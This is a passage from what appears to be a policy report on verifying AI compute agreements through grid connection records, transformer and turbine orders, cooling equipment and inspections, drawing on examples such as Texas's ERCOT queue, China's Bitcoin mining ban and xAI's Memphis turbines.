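The 20.2 million figure is in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is smaller. The 15% figure seems to come from an earlier count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. Epoch AI has since located much more computing capacity.

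| Date | Sites covered | Share of world AI compute located |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | About 15% |
| 31 March 2026 | Not given | 26% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| 3 December 2026 | About 99 | 46% |

The latest figure is uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Still, Epoch AI, a research group using mostly public sources, tripled its coverage in about a year, while the total was growing fast. The remaining sites will probably be harder to cover, because Epoch AI started with the largest.

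Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* traces chips to owners by inferring ownership from company disclosures and analysts' estimates, not by following individual chips. This works because ownership is concentrated. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so they account for about 14.3 million of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents with a named owner. If chips spread to many more buyers, the same method would leave more of them without a named owner.

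Chipmakers often don't know where their chips end up, because they deliver them to companies that assemble servers, but transformer makers usually have a delivery address. A verifier with records from both could ask why a company that owns 20,000 chips has never received the equipment to power them.

The ownership estimates also leave out smuggled chips. Analysts can look for these by comparing what two countries report about the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be about 80,000 chips. Customs analysts could run the same comparison on transformers, but they could infer little about AI from a gap.

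### A hypothetical screen of transformer orders

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a register receives 10,000 transformer orders a year, 5 of them for undeclared AI sites. The agency screens every order for warning signs, such as a newly formed buyer, a rating too large for the declared use or a site with no construction under way. Suppose the screen catches 80% of the orders for undeclared sites and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

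The screen flags 4 of the 5 undeclared sites and 2% of the 9,995 ordinary orders, or about 200. The agency therefore has about 204 cases to investigate, and only 4 of them, about 2%, are undeclared sites. The screen is fairly accurate, but undeclared sites are so rare that most of the flags are false alarms.

Suppose the agency has a second screen, based on cooling equipment delivered to the same address, with the same accuracy and errors independent of the first's. On average, it would also flag 3.2 of the 4 real cases but only 4 of the 200 false alarms.

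| Which orders to investigate | Undeclared sites found, out of 5 | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the transformer screen | 4.0 | 200 | 2% |
| Flagged by both screens | 3.2 | 4 | 44% |
| Flagged by either screen | 4.8 | 396 | 1% |

Before any screening, the odds that a given order is for an undeclared site are 1 to 1,999. A screen flags 80% of orders for undeclared sites and 2% of other orders, so each independent flag multiplies the odds by 40. One flag raises them to about 1 to 50, and a second raises them to about 4 to 5.

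If the agency investigated only the orders that both screens flag, it would miss more sites. It could instead start with those orders, about seven in all, and investigate the other flagged orders as time allowed.

The drop to 4 false alarms depends mostly on the assumption that the two screens are independent. A conventional data center also buys large transformers and chillers, so it could easily trigger both. If 50 of the 200 false alarms were sites like that, the second screen would remove almost none of those 50. About 53 false alarms would remain instead of 4, and only about 6% of the double flags would be correct. A better second signal would be one that conventional data centers rarely trigger, such as a large delivery of liquid-cooling equipment.

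A buyer who knew the warning signs could also avoid them, for example by using an established company and a plausible factory site. If such evasion cut the first screen's detection rate from 80% to 20%, the screen would find one undeclared site a year among about 200 false alarms.

Even so, 204 cases a year is about four a week, and the IAEA carries out roughly 3,000 inspections and other field checks a year. A phone call or a satellite image could settle many of the transformer cases. Military bases and weapons plants also buy transformers, and those cases would be harder because a government might refuse to let inspectors in whether or not the site held AI chips.

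## What grid connection records reveal

A utility knows a site's address, because it has to run a line there, and it usually learns how many megawatts the site needs well before construction finishes. The maker of a transformer, by contrast, may not know where it ended up or what it powers. How much a verifier can learn from the utility's records depends on how far the project has progressed and on whether the government will share them.

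### From request to meter

The table covers the steps in connecting a large American data center to the transmission grid. The order varies by utility, and some steps overlap.

| Step | What the file records | Who holds it | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Applicant, location, megawatts, desired start date | Local utility, and the grid operator for the largest sites | Usually only regional totals |
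| Study | Electrical model of the site, upgrades the grid needs | Utility and grid operator | Rarely |
| Deposit | Proof of control over the land, financial security | Utility | Rarely |
| Agreement | Contracted megawatts by year, payment terms, sometimes the end customer | Utility, sometimes the state regulator | Sometimes, with parts blacked out |
| Substation | Equipment ratings, line routes, building permits | Utility, contractors, local government | Often in part |
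| Energization | Approval date, megawatts allowed | Utility and grid operator | Usually only totals |
| Metering | Electricity use, often every 15 minutes | Utility | No |

The applicant for a grid connection is often a shell company with an uninformative name, and local officials may have agreed in writing not to say who is behind it. The number of megawatts isn't very informative either, since a steel mill and a data center can both request 100 MW. Maksimov, in *Information Is Power*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that developers report the site's peak demand, which the utility can use to decide how much to build but not to predict how the site will draw power.

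The grid connection study is the first step that could distinguish a data center from an industrial site. Engineers simulate what happens when the voltage dips, which requires a model of how the site responds within fractions of a second. Thousands of servers behind backup batteries respond differently from furnaces or motors. But the models developers submit are often poor. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, had reviewed 290 of them by August 2026 and found about 18% acceptable on first review, according to its presentation (ERCOT, 2026).

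Building the substation is the first step that people outside the utility can see for themselves. Its transformers and incoming lines are visible in satellite images and give a rough upper limit on the site's power.

### How much of the queue is real

Texas has the largest published queue. In August 2026 it held more than 1,800 projects totaling over 474 GW, according to the Texas Tribune, and about 90% of that was for data centers. The data center share, roughly 427 GW, is 14 times the power Epoch AI estimates all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need. Most of that data center capacity can't be built soon, and much of it probably never will be.

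A breakdown from April, in Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*, shows how few projects had got far:

| Status in April 2026 | GW | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321.0 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Study requirements met | 22.0 | 5% |
| Approved to energize, not yet running | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Energized | 5.9 | 1.3% |
| Total | 445.8 | 100% |

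The last rows understate how much will eventually open, because the queue includes projects planned for as late as 2033. But a request costs little, so a developer can file several and build only one, or file without a customer and hope to find one later. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025), the state regulator, calls the load in such requests "phantom" load.

Nobody has a reliable count of the duplicates. The best evidence is how developers respond when a place in the queue starts to cost money. In 2025 Ohio's regulator made large new data centers pay for at least 85% of the power they book, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Data center requests to the utility AEP Ohio then fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW. In Texas, developers submitted about 205 GW for Batch Zero, ERCOT's first joint study of large projects, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026). That is 43% of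 the August queue, though some of the rest may be genuine projects at an early stage. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects 50–60% of planned data center capacity to come online. That estimate probably leaves out many of the most speculative requests.

Other regions have no comparable total. In the PJM grid, which stretches from New Jersey to Illinois and includes Virginia, developers apply to their local utility. In September 2025, Virginia's main utility, Dominion Energy, reported about 47 GW of data center demand at some stage of contracting, but only about 10 GW had reached a full service agreement. In the Southeast, Southern Company reported more than 50 GW of possible demand from large customers that year. Adding these figures would count some developers more than once.

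A signed agreement is better evidence because the developer loses money by withdrawing. AEP Texas, which had 41 GW under contract through 2030, requires developers to fund construction upfront, prove they control the site and disclose overlapping requests. AEP still warns that opening dates depend on the available power supply.

In March 2026 the Texas regulator proposed a non-refundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt for large grid connections, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. It dropped the fee from the final rule in September, according to *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026). The fee for a 100 MW site would have been $5 million, while the 64,000 H100s that such a site can hold would cost about $2.6 billion at $40,000 each. The fee would therefore have discouraged speculators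 but hardly affected anyone who had the chips.

Connection requests for projects that may never be built are a bigger problem for grid planners than for inspectors, because planners have to decide now which lines to build, while inspectors can wait to see which projects break ground. Inspectors need to worry about data centers that are recorded as factories, and about those that never applied for a connection because they took over a closed factory's or run on their own turbines.

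### Disclosure rules in late 2026

Texas seems to be collecting more information about planned data centers than any other American state. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers seeking connection, covering their expected power and water use, on-site generation and public subsidies, according to Utility Dive. ERCOT paused approvals for data centers of 75 MW or more while it checked their eligibility. The audit covers about 250 to 300 projects, according to ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026).

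ERCOT's checks resemble part of an equipment register. Depending on how a project qualified, its developer may have to declare that it has secured equipment with delivery times of 18 months or more. ERCOT lists purchase orders and delivery schedules as possible proof. The developer may also have to confirm the end customer and show binding contracts with its builders. ERCOT can inspect some sites whose developers want power before April 2027, and it plans to file its findings on 10 December 2026.

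The checks have two large gaps. Developers of projects between 25 and 75 MW only have to answer an information request. In April there were 157 such projects, with a combined requested load of 8,766 MW. The audit also does not cover sites that already have power. Neither Texas nor the federal government keeps a database of data centers, so the Texas Tribune did its own count and found at least 335 operating in the state.

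A foreign verifier could read ERCOT's public reports, local building permits and developers' announcements. Purchase orders and customer contracts would probably stay confidential unless a treaty required their disclosure. ERCOT also plans to produce a confidential version of one report, naming the projects that didn't respond. An inspector would find that version more useful than the public one.

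Federal rules are less settled. On 18 June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for large users, according to Texas RE (2026), the reliability body for the Texas grid. In October FERC rejected most of PJM's plan, partly because it found that the plan intruded on the states' authority (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In November PJM proposed studying large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). If FERC accepts the proposal, PJM would gain a regional view of requests that local utilities now receive separately. The public filings mostly concern the rules, so a foreign government would learn little from them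 about particular sites.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, issued its highest level of alert about data centers on 4 May 2026. The first action it urged was to collect detailed information on computing loads. But its standards bind the companies that run the grid, not their customers, so a data center can decline to answer.

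NERC wants this information to prevent blackouts, but some of it would also be useful to an inspector. Maksimov notes that most large loads have no real-time monitoring, so engineers investigating a disturbance have to use recordings from nearby. A recorder fast enough for that work could probably also detect the once-a-second swings that Kimpson and colleagues used to identify training in simulations. If NERC gets the information it wants, American data centers may end up with suitable meters for reasons unrelated to AI agreements. Foreign inspectors would still need permission to see the recordings, which the United States would treat as sensitive.

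The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) has a voluntary pilot survey of 196 data center operators in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, D.C. It asks about electricity use, servers and cooling. An earlier pilot got responses from 9 of the 50 data centers it contacted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). The EIA's head has said a mandatory national survey will follow, but Maksimov points out that no law or regulation yet requires one. Maksimov also proposes that the agency anonymize the answers before publishing them, which would make them nearly useless for finding a particular site.

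Under a 2023 directive and a 2024 regulation, the European Union already requires data centers with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment to report their location, operator, floor area, electricity use and cooling water every year. Half a megawatt powers fewer than 400 H100s, so the threshold is low enough to help verify even strict compute limits. But operators don't have to list their chips, and data centers that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt. The European Commission keeps the figures for individual sites confidential, so a foreign verifier would get only the published totals today. Under an agreement, the EU could in principle hand over a nearly complete list of civilian sites without collecting new data.

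In China, a developer needs an energy review before building a project that would use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours a year, or energy equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of coal, under the 2023 version of the rules. For a site running around the clock, 5 million kilowatt-hours a year is an average of about 570 kW. The review covers expected energy use and efficiency, and a state-owned grid company then connects and meters the site. In principle, the Chinese government should therefore know more about its country's data centers than the US government knows about American ones. But the rules exempt projects involving state secrets from preparing a separate energy report, so the sites of most interest to a foreign inspector may not have one.

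Some local Chinese governments post investment approvals online. In July 2025 Bloomberg News used such approvals, tender documents and company filings to identify plans for about three dozen data centers in western China that together called for more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. It could not establish how the companies expected to get the chips. Finding that many planned sites from public records is a good result for outsiders, but the developers weren't trying to hide them. A government that joined an AI agreement and meant to cheat could stop posting the approvals.

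### Cryptocurrency mining as a test

A Bitcoin mine, where computers run to earn new coins, looks much like a data center to a utility. China's ban on mining is therefore a useful test of whether a state that controls its grid can find hidden computing. In May 2021 China's central government called for a crackdown on mining. Several provinces ordered mines to close, and in June Sichuan told power companies to cut off 26 suspected mines. The government owned the grid and, at least officially, wanted to find the miners.

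The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, published the best-known estimates of each country's share of the world's Bitcoin mining, measured by computing power. Hashrate Index, a data service for the mining industry, has made a more recent estimate using the same measure.

| Date | China's estimated share | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 76% | Cambridge |
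| April 2021 | 46% | Cambridge |
| July 2021 | 0% | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22% | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21% | Cambridge |
| October 2025 | 14% | Hashrate Index |

The crackdown clearly closed a lot of mines. The Bitcoin network's total computing power, which anyone can estimate from how fast the network produces blocks, fell by about half between May and early July 2021. But many mines survived or came back. Bitcoin mining used roughly 100 terawatt-hours worldwide in 2022, and 21% of that is an average of 2.4 GW, enough to run about 1.5 million H100s and their cooling.

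These shares are uncertain. Cambridge estimated them from the internet addresses of miners who connected to a few cooperating mining pools, which combine many miners' work and share the earnings. The pools covered well under half of the network, and a miner can disguise an address with a virtual private network. The zero for July 2021 is almost certainly wrong. Nobody could have built a fifth of the world's mining capacity in the next two months, so many of the miners had probably hidden their addresses during the summer and then stopped. Another data company, CryptoQuant, put China's share in late 2025 at 15–20%, but it had no access to Chinese electricity meter readings either.

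It is also hard to tell whether the authorities failed to find the remaining mines or left them alone. Reuters reported in November 2025 that miners had returned to places with cheap surplus electricity, such as Xinjiang, where local governments and power producers stood to gain from selling it.

Xiao Yi, the Communist Party secretary of the city of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, supported a mining company that used about 10% of the city's electricity between 2017 and 2020. According to Chinese state media, Xiao had departments fabricate statistical reports and change how they classified the power use. The utility had metered the electricity, so the concealment depended on how the records classified it. A court sentenced Xiao to life in prison in 2023 for bribery and abuse of power.

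Chinese authorities found the smallest miners by looking at network traffic instead of electricity. In 2021, regulators in Jiangsu province identified 4,502 internet addresses communicating with mining pools. The miners behind them used about 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 2.4 kW per address, which is too little for a power company to have picked them out from their bills. This method wouldn't work well for AI, because a miner has to contact a pool or the wider Bitcoin network to get paid, while a hidden data center could train a model on a closed network.

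AI would be easier to find than mining in another respect, because most AI training needs many chips close together. Miners can scatter their machines among small sites with slow internet connections, and they lose little by switching them off during an inspection. China could therefore probably find large AI sites, if it wanted to, more reliably than it found mining sites under the ban. The ban is much weaker evidence about small AI sites.

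Malaysia has searched for miners mainly through electricity theft. Its energy ministry told parliament in November 2025 that illegal miners had cost the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, about 4.6 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion) since 2020, and that investigators had identified 13,827 premises. The utility can put a meter on the substation that feeds a neighborhood and compare the reading with the customers' own meters:

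unmetered use = electricity leaving the substation − electricity billed to customers − normal line losses

If the result is large, investigators search the area, sometimes with heat-sensing drones. The losses come to about 333,000 ringgit per site. If electricity cost half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour and a typical site ran for a year before discovery, it drew about 76 kW, enough for roughly 50 H100s with cooling.

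That is impressively small, but the method works only because the miners steal electricity. A miner who pays for it leaves no gap between the two meters, and neither would a data center that a government was hiding.

### When the violator keeps the records

A state that breaks an AI agreement can order its utility to delete a site from the records that inspectors see, or to list the site as an aluminum plant. The governments of China and Malaysia were looking for other people's computers, whereas foreign inspectors would be looking for a government's own computers and would have to start from records prepared by that government.

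If a utility deletes a site from its records, inspectors might still find a gap, because the site's electricity has to come from power plants and pass through lines and substations. To hide the gap, the utility would have to alter several sets of records consistently. Comparing a country's total electricity supply with its recorded use is too coarse to reveal a missing site, since a 0.1% error in China's electricity use would hide an average load of 1.1 GW. The gap is much easier to see at a single substation. If a substation supplies 200 MW, a hidden 16 MW site would use 8% of that, which is probably more than measurement errors and unexpected losses could explain.

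Labeling a data center's load as another business's is harder to catch, because the totals still add up. An inspector would have to check whether activity at the site matches the declared business. An aluminum smelter, for example, takes in alumina and ships out metal, and a data center does neither. This requires a site visit, though a satellite image may be enough if the declared business is heavy industry.

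Wasil and colleagues separate methods that a state can use on its own from those that need the other side's consent, such as inspections. For grid records, the most valuable rights would be to place sealed meters at substations of the inspectors' choosing, read the original meter data instead of a summary, and visit customers at short notice. Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular interviews with staff. Inspectors could interview utility engineers too, because those who maintain a line would recognize a false customer name.

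Random checks would work better against a program with many sites than against a single one. Suppose a country has 10,000 substations and inspectors check 300 at random each year. If the state has one hidden site, there is a 3% chance that inspectors check its substation in a given year. If it spreads its chips over 20 sites on different substations, the chance that they check at least one rises to about 46%. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that a check always exposes the site, which is optimistic. It also assumes that the state lets inspectors into every substation, including those that feed military bases.

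Some evidence doesn't depend on the utility, such as satellite images or the kind of published material the CIA used to study the Urals grid. To protect satellite monitoring, Wasil and colleagues suggest a commitment like those in the START nuclear treaties, under which the United States and Russia agreed not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites.

An outsider can also measure the grid directly. When a large load suddenly disconnects, the frequency rises slightly across the connected network. Researchers at the University of Tennessee record such changes with sensors that plug into ordinary wall sockets, and they estimate where an event began from the order in which the sensors register it. An embassy could run one of these sensors without asking anyone, and the host government couldn't edit the readings. In Virginia in 2024, a fault led 60 data centers to switch to their own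 generators almost at once, and the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand. But the method only works for sudden events like this one, and it would be much more likely to detect a cluster of data centers that size than a single hidden one.

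## How far substitutes and new factories weaken the shortage

Long waits for large transformers and gas turbines would give inspectors time to ask questions before a data center opens. Those waits may be much shorter by the early 2030s, when chips could be widespread. Manufacturers are building new factories, and developers are already finding ways to do without the scarcest equipment.

### Waiting times and order books

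| Equipment | Wait for a new order | Backlog and output |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy gas turbines | 4 to 7 years | GE Vernova: 116 GW of orders and reservations, output of about 20 GW a year |
| Large transformers | More than 2 years on average, 4 or 5 at worst | No comparable total |
| Switchgear | Often several years for high-voltage breakers | No comparable total |
| Chillers | Usually months, from vendors' own quotes | No comparable total |

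The wait times for turbines and switchgear come from *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026), a study of ways to power AI sites in the United States. The evidence for chillers is weak because vendors' quotes vary with size and model.

Much of the wait for a turbine is for a place on the production line. GE Vernova (2026) reported that its gas turbine orders and reservations grew from 100 to 116 GW in the second quarter, and it expected them to reach at least 125 GW by the end of the year. The company was on track to produce 20 GW a year by the third quarter, according to tEDmag's *GE Vernova Reports Strong 2Q 2026 Performance* (2026). At that rate, the full 116 GW would take nearly six years to build, but 63 GW of that is reservations, and the 53 GW of firm orders would take less than three years. Martucci's *GE Vernova gas turbine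 backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026) reports that the company was already taking reservations for 2031.

The industry as a whole has a similar gap between firm orders and quoted waits. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put turbine orders at 110 GW at the end of 2025, against factory capacity of 60 to 70 GW a year, according to EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026). Those orders would take less than two years to fill, and Wood Mackenzie described the order book as full through 2027, but it also gave lead times of six years. Reservations and the shortage of single-crystal blades probably explain part of the difference.

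Buyers also wait longer for transformers than it takes to build them. *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that delivery took about six months four years ago and takes more than two years now. The US Department of Energy found that large units took 5 to 16 months in 2010, when factories had spare capacity. If the work itself takes about as long as it did then, a buyer who now waits two years spends at least eight months of that in the queue. *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid* (Dunlop, 2026) cites the consultancy PwC's figure of up to four years for the biggest units. Transport can add months, since the United States has only about ten railcars that can carry the heaviest loads, according to *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid* (Cobb County Courier).

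Some people in the industry deny that there is a real shortage of transformers. According to POWER Magazine, they argue that the bottleneck is how buyers order the equipment, not how much factories can make. Even if they are only partly right, a buyer who orders early and accepts a standard design could get a transformer well before the average customer.

Inspectors can count on only as much warning as it takes to build a machine, perhaps a year, because a buyer can skip the queue that is included in the table's lead times. A developer could take over another company's reservation and receive a turbine years sooner than a new customer would. A register would therefore have to record transfers of reservations, or inspectors might learn the real buyer's name only at delivery. A government can also order its own factories to serve a secret project first.

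### The Johns Hopkins forecast

The most detailed forecast of the American shortage is *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026), a paper by two Johns Hopkins University engineers in Cell Reports Sustainability. It covers transformers and the power electronics that connect solar farms, wind turbines, batteries, car chargers and data centers to the grid, but not gas turbines or cooling.

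Yao and Dvorkin first estimated how much equipment the United States will need each year through 2030, for new projects and to replace old units. They then calculated how much steel, copper and other material each type of equipment contains. From data on trade and industrial production, they estimated how much of each material the manufacturers could get. They used a model to divide the materials among the types of equipment, giving priority to grid transformers. The table shows the demand left unmet in the model, in gigavolt-amperes (GVA), which are roughly gigawatts.

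| Year | Moderate growth, all equipment | High growth, all equipment | High growth, grid transformers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2027 | 36 GVA (7%) | 55 GVA (11%) | 0 |
| 2029 | 43 GVA (8%) | 63 GVA | 0 |
| 2030 | 120 GVA (16%) | 270 GVA (28.5%) | 107 GVA (14.5%) |
| 2030 with trade disruption | Not modeled | 343 GVA (36%) | 185 GVA (25%) |

Copper runs short first, in 2027. In the trade-disruption case, countries outside a group of allies and close partners supply 70% less material, and most of the extra shortage falls on transformers. The high-growth shortfall in 2030 ranges from 21% to 37%, depending on where the share of industrial materials that goes to this equipment falls within its 2012 to 2021 range.

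Data centers could account for as much as two-thirds of the shortfall, according to Tuddenham. But in the moderate case for 2030, the missing transformers and backup power units inside data centers come to only 18 GVA, or 15% of the total. The two-thirds figure presumably also includes the power plants and grid connections that utilities would build to serve data centers, or refers to a different year.

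The forecast is a poor guide to delivery times. Yao and Dvorkin had little data on factories, so they used materials as a stand-in for manufacturing capacity, and they left out prices, inventories and substitution. Their model shows no shortage in 2025, yet Wood Mackenzie estimated that US supply of power transformers would fall 30% short of demand that year, according to Solar Builder's *Less than meets the eye*. Factories could easily have been at capacity while copper was still plentiful. The model also shows no shortage of grid transformers until 2030, partly because it assumes that supply goes to them first.

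In a real market, scarce equipment would go to whoever pays most. In *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026), Dvorkin says that utilities have to outbid other buyers, including data center developers who can pay extra for speed. A shortage is therefore more likely to delay a rural utility than a government with a secret AI program.

### Other ways to get power

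Developers have a strong financial reason to pay for substitutes rather than wait. The 64,000 H100s in the earlier 100 MW example would cost about $2.6 billion. If they stay useful for five years, leaving them idle for one year wastes about $500 million. Wood Mackenzie expects turbines to cost up to $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, or $60 million for the whole site. A developer could pay several times that and still save money by starting a year earlier.

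Newkirk and colleagues compared power sources for each US location by adding the value of the computing lost during construction to the cost of the electricity. Solar panels with batteries were rarely the cheapest option on electricity costs alone. With lost computing included, a solar and battery system that runs entirely on direct current was the cheapest in 85% of locations, or 55% if gas equipment arrived faster. That system never connects to the grid, and it changes voltages with electronic converters instead of the transformers an ordinary site would use.

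| Substitute | Record it can avoid | What it leaves instead |
|---|---|---|
| Small or used turbines | New heavy turbine order | Gas supply, hot exhaust, repair shop records |
| Piston engines | Turbine order, grid request | Fuel supply, exhaust, frequent servicing |
| Fuel cells | Turbine order, grid request | Gas supply, sales by a few makers |
| Solar panels and batteries | Grid request, gas supply, sometimes transformers | A very large solar field |
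| An old factory's grid connection | Grid request, often the transformer order | A changed pattern of electricity use, new cooling equipment |

Used turbines are the hardest to track with a register of new sales. The head of the repair company EthosEnergy called the second-hand market "very, very hot" in an interview that EconoTimes cites. In April 2026, PROENERGY announced that it would supply the data center developer Crusoe with 13 generating units of 50 MW each by the summer of 2027. Each unit uses an overhauled core from an old aircraft engine. If GE Aerospace had to report its sales of new engines, the reports would cover most aeroderivative turbines but none of these units, which total 650 MW. Inspectors would have to learn about them from the overhaul shops.

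Piston engines that burn gas or diesel typically produce a few megawatts each, so a 16 MW site could run on half a dozen. Many companies make them for ships, hospitals and backup power. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity without burning it. The American maker Bloom Energy said in 2025 that it had delivered a system to an Oracle data center in 55 days. Bloom dominates this small market, so a state that bought fuel cells to avoid turbine makers might have even fewer suppliers to choose from. Batteries can cover peaks in demand, which lets a data center open with a smaller grid connection, but they can't power a site by themselves.

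Any site that runs on gas needs a steady supply of it. A 16 MW site using small turbines that convert 35% of the fuel's energy into electricity would burn gas at a rate of about 46 MW, or roughly 100,000 cubic meters a day. A pipeline company would see demand equal to that of some 20,000 American homes. Without a pipeline, the site would need four or five tanker trucks of liquefied gas every day.

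On-site generation also increases the heat a site gives off. If this site drew its power from the grid, it would give off about 16 MW of heat. With its own turbines, it gives off all 46 MW of the fuel's energy, nearly three times as much. Turbine exhaust can be around 500°C, so it stands out in a thermal image much more clearly than the warm air from a cooling system.

Solar power avoids the gas and the exhaust but needs a lot of land. Based on Newkirk and colleagues' measurements, 10,000 H100s use about 9 MW on average during training, or roughly 10.5 MW with cooling. If panels average a quarter of their rated power over the year, the site needs at least 42 MW of panels, which would cover nearly a square kilometer. It needs more to get through cloudy weeks. Satellites can easily see a solar farm that size, and one with no power line leading away from it would be worth investigating.

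A closed factory may be the best choice for a state that wants to hide a data center. In early 2026 the data center company TeraWulf bought a closed aluminum smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky, with a grid connection of about 480 MW. That sale was public, but if a government did the same thing in secret, the utility's records would already show a large industrial customer at that address.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis

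xAI's first large data center shows what a developer in a hurry can do and how outsiders can check on it. In 2024 the company converted a former Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and had its Colossus computer running within months. The local utility could supply only a fraction of the power at first. xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers, many of them rented, and ran them while it waited for a 150 MW grid connection.

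Local officials treated the turbines as temporary equipment, and xAI started them before it had an air quality permit. In January 2025 it applied for a permit for 15 turbines. In March the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group that opposed the turbines, had the site photographed from a plane and counted 35, with a combined capacity of about 420 MW. The mayor of Memphis said only 15 were in use.

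A turbine looks much the same in an ordinary photograph whether or not it is running, so in April the law center commissioned a second flight with a thermal camera, which showed at least 33 turbines giving off heat. In July the county approved permanent use of 15. By then xAI had its grid connection and was removing some of the others.

The flights, made with a small plane and a camera, corrected an official count by a factor of two without xAI's help, but the data center's location was already well known.

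A hidden site would be harder to detect. The Memphis turbines averaged 12 MW, and one that size could power about 7,700 H100s and their cooling. A small undeclared data center might show up as only one or two hot spots in an industrial district, and a hostile government would not let a foreign plane fly over it.

xAI's turbines didn't replace the grid connection so much as fill the time until it was ready. The utility had a request from xAI for 150 MW on file throughout. Commercial developers will often leave both kinds of evidence, since grid power is usually cheaper in the long run. A state that cared more about secrecy than cost could stay on turbines permanently.

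### Cooling without chillers

In January 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that data centers using its new Rubin systems would need no water chillers, because the systems can take cooling water at 45°C. Shares in several chiller makers fell the next day.

The claim makes physical sense. A data center needs a chiller when its cooling water has to be colder than the outside air can make it. A dry cooler, a large radiator with fans, can cool water to within several degrees of the air temperature. If the servers accept 45°C water, a dry cooler alone is enough on all but extremely hot days. Older air-cooled servers need lower temperatures, and Newkirk and colleagues find that chillers matter most in hot, humid places.

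Chillers won't disappear from AI sites immediately. An operator in Arizona may want some for the hottest afternoons, and one with a mix of old and new servers may need them for most of the summer. But a register of chiller sales would increasingly miss the sites with the newest Nvidia chips, while still listing hospitals and office towers.

Dry coolers would be a poor replacement for large chillers in the register, because they consist mostly of pipes, fins and fans and far more companies can make them. However, they take up space on the roof or beside the building, where they are visible from above, and they give off the same heat at a higher temperature than a chilled-water system would need.

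Liquid-cooled systems still normally need coolant distribution units, which are better evidence of AI than chillers are. But a register that tracked these units instead of chillers would miss sites where a state used older or less dense chips, which it could cool with air. Those sites would need chillers in a warm climate, or just fans and filters in a cold one. No single type of cooling equipment is used at every site inspectors would want to find, so a register would have to cover several types and would still have gaps.

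### Equipment already installed

A register of orders records the equipment that factories deliver each year, but not the equipment that already exists. In Yao and Dvorkin's model, about 90% of the transformers installed in a given year are still in service 30 years later under either lifetime assumption.

If old equipment retires at a rate *r* each year and the total stock grows at a rate *g*, the share that the register has never recorded after *t* years is:

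unrecorded share = ((1 − r) / (1 + g))^t

If a country has 1,000 GW of transformers when an agreement starts, retires 2% of the old ones each year and increases the total by 3% a year, 61% of its transformers after ten years would predate the agreement and be missing from the register. After twenty years, 37% would be. These rates are illustrative, but the register would not be close to complete within a decade at any plausible rates. One-thousandth of the original stock is 1 GW, which could power about 640,000 H100s and their cooling.

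A register becomes complete sooner when it covers shorter-lived equipment. In Yao and Dvorkin's model, only about 35% of data center backup power units last ten years. If a type of equipment retired at 10% a year instead of 2%, 26% of it would still be unrecorded after ten years. This is a modest reason to include backup power and cooling in a register, even though their makers are harder to monitor.

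A state can move an old transformer to a new site, but it often won't suit the site's voltage and connections, because manufacturers make only about 1.3 large transformers per design on average (Pereira, 2026, *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*). The state can avoid this problem by putting the data center where the transformer already is.

An agreement would therefore need an inventory of existing equipment at the start. Nuclear inspectors face the same task when a country first accepts inspections. After North Korea gave the IAEA its initial declaration in 1992, chemical analysis of samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. Inspectors would have no such chemical record for transformers. They could learn from a nameplate when and where a transformer was made, but not whether its owner had left others off the inventory.

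Inspectors could still make a useful start without counting everything. Utilities keep lists of their large transformers for testing and maintenance, and satellite images of substations would show whether the lists left out many. Inspectors could then concentrate on equipment with no obvious use, such as spares in storage and transformers at closed factories or retired power plants. Tamper-evident seals on those units would show if anyone connected them. Inspectors would need to check each seal occasionally, which is manageable for a few thousand large units but probably not for every 20 MVA transformer in the country.

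### Whether the shortage will last

| Development | Date |
|---|---|
| Siemens Energy adds US transformer capacity | 2027 |
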